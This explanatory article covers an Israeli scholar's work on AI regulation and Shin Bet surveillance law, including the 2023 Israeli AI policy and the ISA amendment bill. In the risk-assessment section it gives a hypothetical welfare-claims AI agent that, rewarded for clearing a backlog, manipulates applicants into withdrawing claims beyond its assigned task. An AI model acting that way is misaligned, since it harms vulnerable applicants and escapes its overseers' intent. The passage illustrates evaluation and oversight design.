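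The article compares the last of these with EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy statute, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The draft AI Act imposed duties such as risk management on the companies behind high-risk systems, but did not add a right to a human decision. Cahane and Dror-Shpoliansky wrote that the Blueprint seemed broader than the GDPR, because it covered more cases and described the human fallback in some detail, including staff training. One of its examples was the automatic removal of social media posts, which they thought might challenge America's lenient treatment of platforms.

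The comparison makes the Blueprint look somewhat stronger than it was, since people can enforce the GDPR in court but could not enforce the Blueprint. The article acknowledges that the Blueprint was non-binding and that, despite its title, it called its contents "principles", not "rights". It still argues that the wording mattered, because ethical principles are vague, whereas rights belong to an established body of law and usually come with remedies. The article notes that the Israeli draft's principles partly overlapped with the Blueprint's but were presented only as recommended ethics for the private sector. In one index of national AI strength, Israel ranked fifth overall but 45th for government strategy.

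They suggested that the Blueprint might be a sign of tighter American regulation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did tighten regulation of AI, and it named the Blueprint among the steps it built on, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### *Human, Machine, State*

*Human, Machine, State* (Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler, 2023) develops the December opinion into a fuller program. According to its English abstract, the book proposes combining ethical principles, rights and binding legislation. Existing rights such as privacy and free speech would need new meanings, and people who deal with algorithmic systems would get new rights that nobody needed before. Protecting people and democracy would take priority over promoting innovation or making government more efficient. The book also gives advice on future-proofing, which Cahane took up again in his later work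 on surveillance.

The joint opinion had not said who would coordinate the regulators. The book proposes a specialised AI regulator, which for the first few years would be a unit inside Israel's existing Regulatory Authority. It would guide the sector regulators, give its views to the Knesset and the courts, and regulate products that no other body covers. It would also comment on government tenders, so that the state buys systems that meet Israeli and foreign standards. The government could fund the unit by resolution, without waiting for a general AI law. That makes the unit easier to set up, but without a statute it would presumably have trouble imposing duties on companies in fields that no sector regulator covers.

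The authors wanted regulators to follow a system from the choice of its purpose and data to its use in the real world. Unlike a medicine, a learning system can change after approval as it receives feedback from its users, so developers would have to keep careful records and continue checking the system after release. Where a particular output cannot be explained, the book proposes an alternative form of transparency, so that the lack of an explanation does not automatically rule the system out.

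In its two-step risk assessment, an assessor asks how dangerous the system could be as designed, and then how likely it is to cause harm outside its intended role. The answers should inform decisions about whether to continue training a model that shows early signs of danger, whether and how to release it, and how well to secure it.

Suppose, as an example that is not from the book, that a welfare office wants an AI agent to process disability claims, which involves reading medical files and writing to applicants. In the first step, the assessor would consider what could go wrong in the agent's ordinary job. It could wrongly refuse people money they depend on, and any leak of the medical files would be serious. In the second step, the assessor would test whether the agent keeps to that job. If managers reward it for clearing the backlog, it might start writing to applicants to talk them out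 of their claims, although nobody asked it to. Even if the agent passed this test, a person would still need to review its refusals because of the risks found in the first step. If it failed, reviewing refusals would not be enough, because the review would miss applicants who had been persuaded to withdraw their claims.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 25, 2023) made a similar division. It proposed "dangerous capability evaluations", which test what a model can do, and "alignment evaluations", which test its propensity to use those abilities for harm. Both works also give cyber attacks and manipulation as examples of dangerous abilities, and use the results to guide decisions about training and release. Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler's book came out later that year, but its English abstract cites no sources, so the resemblance is not enough to show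 that they borrowed the idea.

The book's method is also broader in scope. It applies to algorithmic systems generally, while Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with extreme risks from general-purpose AI. A simple scoring program may treat people unjustly within its role even if it has no tendency to leave that role, so the first step would matter most for many of the systems that public bodies use.

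### The case for light rules, and what Israel adopted

The government favored sector rules because nobody yet knew how companies would use AI or which laws would need changing. It advised against a general law "at this stage". Sector regulators already know their industries and can enforce rules. The ministry also wanted to avoid requirements unique to Israel, which could become a barrier for Israeli companies. IAPP's *Proactive caution* cites an official estimate that high-tech produces 18 percent of Israel's GDP, nearly twice its share in the United States.

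Cahane and his colleagues answered that the uncertainty had already shrunk greatly by the end of 2022, because products that generate text and images were on the market. Events supported the government more on this point. The EU had to add rules for general-purpose models to its draft AI Act after ChatGPT appeared, so an Israeli law copied from the 2021 draft would have needed revision almost at once. This is a reason to write a law in general terms, but it doesn't show that voluntary principles are enough.

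The Tachlith Institute, an Israeli policy institute, and the Federmann center sent the ministry a different response, signed by Elad Gil and Tal Mimran. Perl had signed the other opinion, so the Federmann center's name appears on both. Gil and Mimran agreed with the government that an economy-wide law would cost local industry too much. But they thought that the government's proposed coordination center would lack real power, and that general-purpose systems might fall outside every sector regulator's authority. They wanted a national "regulator of regulators" that would have binding authority over policy and hear appeals from people harmed by a sector regulator's decision. They took the idea from the 2018 draft cyber law. Although they opposed a general law, their regulator would have more power over the other regulators than the one in Cahane's book, which would mainly instruct and advise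 them.

They also wanted all regulators to use one method, published in 2021 by the American legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard. A regulator first works out what is uncertain. With a machine that diagnoses patients, it may be unclear whether the rules on medical devices apply, whether applying them would serve their purpose, or whether the health ministry has the power and expertise to decide. The regulator then chooses between permitting the technology for now and restricting it. Finally, it extends the existing law, writes new rules or creates a new system of regulation. Gil and Mimran accepted soft regulation in general but made an exception for AI that immediately and significantly affects basic rights, if later rules might come too late. Their example was the filtering of posts by social media platforms, which had grown powerful before governments tried to regulate them.

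Neither response changed the government's main choices. IAPP reported that the innovation minister, Ofir Akunis, endorsed the final policy on December 13, 2023. It kept the draft's principles, with some additions, according to AYR's *A final version has been published of the Israeli Government's document* (2023), a law firm's client update. DataGuidance's *Israel* explains that regulation would be sector by sector and that the guidance to regulators covered AI in the private sector. The government also promised a knowledge centre on AI, according to Hayadan's *Israel adopts international principles for innovation and responsible use of artificial intelligence*.

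In August 2024 the Knesset passed a large amendment to the Privacy Protection Law, one of the statutes that the joint opinion had recommended that the government update. The amendment took effect a year later. In September 2024 Israel signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. The convention covers public authorities' use of AI, which the 2023 policy left out, but it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

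## The bill to widen Shin Bet powers and the doctoral research, 2024 to 2026

On December 11, 2023, the Ministry of Justice published a draft bill to amend the ISA Law. The Gaza war was two months old, and some Israeli commentators accused the government of using the war to seize authoritarian powers. In his 2024 Lawfare article, Cahane called this view sensationalist. He thought the bill was mainly a response to court cases that had begun before the war.

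### The petition against section 11

On May 31, 2022, ACRI asked the High Court to strike down section 11 of the ISA Law, the legal basis of the Tool, or to require a series of amendments. Earlier petitions had challenged only the Tool's use against the coronavirus.

In *Limit the ISA's Surveillance Authorities Over Citizens and Residents*, ACRI objected to the secret rules and to searches without a warrant. It also argued that section 11 never explicitly authorises the Shin Bet to collect everyone's metadata and store it in a database, that no outside body supervises the searches, and that journalists' sources have no specific protection. The Shin Bet also uses the data to vet candidates for public posts. Under the Israeli doctrine of "primary arrangements", parliament itself must decide general policy and its guiding principles, so the secret rules are a constitutional problem as well as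 a practical one.

In his June 2022 commentary for about:intel, Cahane wrote that ACRI faced "an onerous challenge". The court had never annulled an authorisation to use the Tool, even for a civilian purpose, and he saw little reason to expect it to be bolder on national security. In 2015 the court had refused to make the Shin Bet publish its yearly number of wiretaps. But he thought public anger about the Tool and police spyware might help the petition.

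He also explained why Israel never had Europe's long dispute over data retention. European governments required phone companies to store metadata in case the authorities needed it later, until the EU's highest court struck down the directive behind those rules. Israel has no such requirement because the companies pass all their metadata to the Shin Bet.

### What the bill would allow

In the introduction to the bill, *תזכיר חוק שירות הביטחון הכללי* (2023), the Prime Minister's Office argued that the bill was needed because the ISA Law was more than twenty years old and private companies now held much of the information that the Shin Bet used to get from public bodies and telephone companies. It also said that terrorists and spies were increasingly active online, so the service needed to be able to disrupt their computers. The office promised clearer limits on the Shin Bet's powers and effective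 oversight.

| Power | Who would approve it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving or collecting databases (section 8A) | The prime minister, after an opinion from the Attorney General, for up to two years at a time | No sensitive data, such as medical, financial or biometric records |
| Giving databases to other bodies (8B) | The head of the Shin Bet | No data on people in Israel's population registry |
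| Searching computers secretly, including with spyware (10) | The prime minister, or a court if the target is a lawyer, doctor, psychologist, social worker or cleric | The information must be essential, with no less intrusive way to get it |
| Disrupting computers or altering and deleting their data (10A) | The prime minister | Only against terrorism or espionage that endangers lives or gravely threatens state security |
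| Ordering companies to hand over metadata (11) | The head of the Shin Bet, for up to five years at a time, within categories the prime minister sets | Internet usage data only for counterterrorism, counterespionage and protecting people |
| New powers over information that the law does not yet include (11A) | A ministerial committee, with the approval of the Knesset's Intelligence Subcommittee | One year, with one more year possible |

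In urgent cases the head of the Shin Bet could alone approve a search or a disruption for 48 hours. The head could also approve taking a database, but nobody could use it until the prime minister agreed.

Cahane saw the power to disrupt computers as the bill's main novelty, and noted that the bill does not specify whose computers the Shin Bet could attack. The limit on giving away databases would presumably not protect Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, because they are not in the Israeli registry. The bill bars the Shin Bet from taking a database of biometric identifiers, but the agency could still derive them from material in other databases, such as photographs of faces, when it needed them in an individual case.

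The bill addresses only part of ACRI's petition. It describes the Shin Bet's powers more explicitly, makes the prime minister weigh the harm to privacy, and requires more detailed reports. But it leaves the important rules secret, adds no independent overseer, and does not require a judge's approval for metadata searches. The Shin Bet could still use most metadata for security vetting. An employee's authorisation to use the data could last twelve months, twice the current limit.

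Cahane thought it highly likely that the Shin Bet was already searching computers remotely, attacking them and acquiring databases under a broad reading of the old law. If so, the bill would at least let the public see that these powers exist. He doubted it would do much more, because its vague wording would let the service add new methods without public scrutiny.

### The objections of January 2024

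On January 15, 2024, Cahane, Shwartz Altshuler and Rachel Aridor Hershkovitz sent the Prime Minister's Office an opinion on the IDI's behalf. (Cahane therefore seems to have been connected with the institute until at least that month.) They agreed that the law needed updating, but thought the bill's tests of necessity and proportionality were mostly nominal because it did not require the Shin Bet to prefer targeted collection to bulk collection. One permitted purpose, securing "people, information and places" that the government chooses, seemed vague enough for a government to use against critics or political rivals.

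They also objected to giving one politician so many decisions, because a prime minister has little expertise in privacy, little time to study each request, and possibly an interest in watching opponents. They suggested that the Attorney General, a former security official and a privacy expert share the decision. They had little faith in reports to parliament, since some former members of the subcommittee had admitted to journalists that they had not properly understood what section 11 allowed.

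The bill's definition of metadata covers internet use other than "the content of a conversation between people". The wording seems intended to protect private messages, but Cahane and his colleagues pointed out that people now also have something like conversations with chatbots and search engines. Read literally, the bill would let the Shin Bet collect in bulk, as metadata, what people type to a chatbot, which can reveal at least as much as a phone call. This is probably the opinion's most useful technical point, and a short amendment could fix the problem.

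They wanted journalists added to the protected professions. The state had admitted in 2022 that the Shin Bet used its metadata to follow journalists' activities without a court order.

On the day they signed the opinion, the European Commission confirmed that Israeli law protects personal data well enough for European companies to send it there. They also warned that the bill could end this status and badly damage Israel's technology industry. Cahane was more measured on Lawfare two months later, where he suggested that the drafters might have excluded sensitive databases partly to satisfy the Commission.

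### Where the bill and the petition stand

When Cahane wrote his blog post on July 18, 2026, the petition had been pending for more than four years, and the bill was still a memorandum, the draft that a ministry publishes before the government sends a bill to the Knesset. An election followed on October 27, according to *Globes* (2026). In November, the bloc led by Gadi Eisenkot began reversing the previous government's judicial and media reforms, according to Swan (2026). It is unclear whether the new majority will take up the Shin Bet bill.

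The bill depends heavily on the Attorney General, who would advise on databases and receive most of the Shin Bet's reports. On July 15, 2026, the outgoing Knesset passed a law letting the government reject the Attorney General's legal interpretations (Ettinger and Freid, 2026, *Knesset passes sweeping law allowing government to override attorney general*). Tova Zimuki (2026) argued in a column for the news site ynet that this would leave the Shin Bet almost without oversight. A bill to repeal the law has since reached its first reading, according to the news site Walla. The episode supports Cahane's view that officials inside the government are not enough of a check on the Shin Bet, although a Knesset majority could weaken an independent commission too.

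### Laws that rarely need reopening

Cahane's 2026 writing is about how the bill is drafted. In the *Israel Law Review* article and the July blog post, Cahane assesses the main ways of future-proofing a law, using the ISA Law as a test case.

He starts with a problem common to all technology law. Parliaments are slow and seldom want to return to the same subject, so technology overtakes their laws. His example is the EU's AI Act, which began with an expert committee in 2018 and was still unfinished when generative AI became widespread. Lawmakers therefore try to "regulate behaviour, not technology".

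Surveillance law has a second uncertainty, because Parliament does not know what technology terrorists and spies will use or what the security services will need to follow them. The services have their own reason to want a durable law, since every amendment means a debate that might expose their methods or reduce their freedom of action. The Knesset held most of its substantive discussions of the original ISA Law behind closed doors, and Cahane thinks the Shin Bet has preferred to avoid another debate since.

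The simplest technique he describes is neutral language. Israel's Wiretap Law covers listening to a "conversation", so the Shin Bet could move from hidden microphones to phone lines and then to computers without a new statute. The bill similarly lets the service "receive" or "collect" databases without defining either word, which could mean copying a database once or drawing data from it continuously. Cahane is suspicious when a government describes an amendment as mere "clarification", because an agency is often asking parliament to approve its secret reading of the old law.

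A related technique is to write principles instead of detailed rules and let officials interpret them. For example, the bill would have the prime minister and the head of the Shin Bet weigh the benefits of data against the harm to privacy.

Agencies also rely on general powers, assuming that a duty to do a job includes permission to use any technology that helps. One example Cahane gives is the police's use of the Hawk-Eye licence-plate system, which Noa Sattath of ACRI described as "in defiance of Israeli law". Another is an AI profiling system that the authorities used at Ben Gurion Airport to choose which arriving passengers to stop. Cahane calls this approach "a broken reed", because Israeli constitutional law requires explicit authorisation before the state infringes a right. The bill would improve on it by giving the Shin Bet explicit authorisation for some of its methods.

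Cahane thinks regulatory experiments, such as sandboxes, are a poor fit for security agencies because they risk harming human rights and there is no regulator to run them. He argues that sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date, make the law more durable while it is in force, because judges and members of parliament have less reason to intervene in a law that will soon expire. His own account of the coronavirus tracking suggests the opposite, since the safeguards improved as short deadlines made the government return to the Knesset.

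The last technique is to let the executive change the arrangement later, which Cahane calls "second-order future-proofing". Under the bill, secret rules would define what counts as communications data, and the prime minister could change that definition with the approval of ministers and a parliamentary committee. Section 11A would go further by letting ministers and the Intelligence Subcommittee give the Shin Bet new kinds of power over information. The clause that the government used for early coronavirus tracking allows only new tasks. Cahane doubts that an outside reader could imagine what situations section 11A is for, and finds that troubling in itself.

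All of these techniques leave decisions for later, mostly to the executive. Someone affected by such a decision under an ordinary law can usually read the rule and challenge it in court. People under secret surveillance generally cannot, so the Shin Bet's own interpretation may stand for years.

Cahane still accepts some future-proofing in security law, because the uncertainty may be so great that detailed legislation would waste parliament's time, and because Israeli politics is so unstable that nobody knows whether the Knesset could return to the subject in four or five years. However, a Knesset that cannot update a law also cannot correct mistakes in it. In return, he asks for transparency, reporting duties, and overseers who have "real teeth" and can examine secret rules and legal interpretations. He also wants somebody whose role is to argue against the agency. The 2024 opinion proposed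 more specific safeguards for section 11A. A court would quickly review any new power before it took effect, and secret approvals would be allowed only in emergencies, with a public notice that the government had used the procedure.

### Is the advice on AI consistent?

In the 2023 book, Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler recommended making AI regulation future-proof. Three years later, Cahane criticised the ISA bill for using future-proofing techniques. The two positions are compatible, mainly because the laws do different things. An AI law puts duties on the companies and public bodies that build and use AI. Broad wording lets a regulator apply the law to a product that nobody foresaw, and a company that disagrees can go to court. The ISA bill gives powers to a security service, so broad wording lets the service do more, and the people affected will probably never find out.

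But the distinction is less clear when the government uses AI. The regulator proposed in the book would be a unit inside the government, and it might have to decide how a flexible rule applies to a ministry or the police. Both kinds of law would cover the airport profiling system, as an AI product and as a surveillance tool. In such cases the regulator would need the independence that Cahane demands of the Shin Bet's overseers. Companies can also fairly object to vague duties, since they have to guess what the law requires, although they can afford lawyers.

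### The doctoral project

Cahane's doctoral project, Digital Rights and Surveillance, includes the question of whether people need new digital rights, according to the ERC project's profile.

Governments can make companies weaken encryption, or they can get around it by reading messages on the phone itself. The remote searches in the ISA bill are an example of the second method. A right to use encryption would therefore give people limited protection unless the law also controlled spyware.

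Social scoring does harm by combining information that may be harmless in separate records. The bill would let the Shin Bet use the databases it acquires for all of its tasks, including vetting people for sensitive jobs. Vetting is much narrower than a score for every citizen and easier to justify, but it also involves judging people's trustworthiness from data they gave to someone else for another purpose.

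OSINT is difficult to regulate because the material is already public. Reading one person's post is hardly an intrusion, but a security service that gathers millions of posts and analyses them by computer can learn things their writers did not mean to reveal. The ISA bill does not specify how far to protect such material. Since it does not define "collect", it is unclear whether copying a social network's public pages would need the prime minister's approval.
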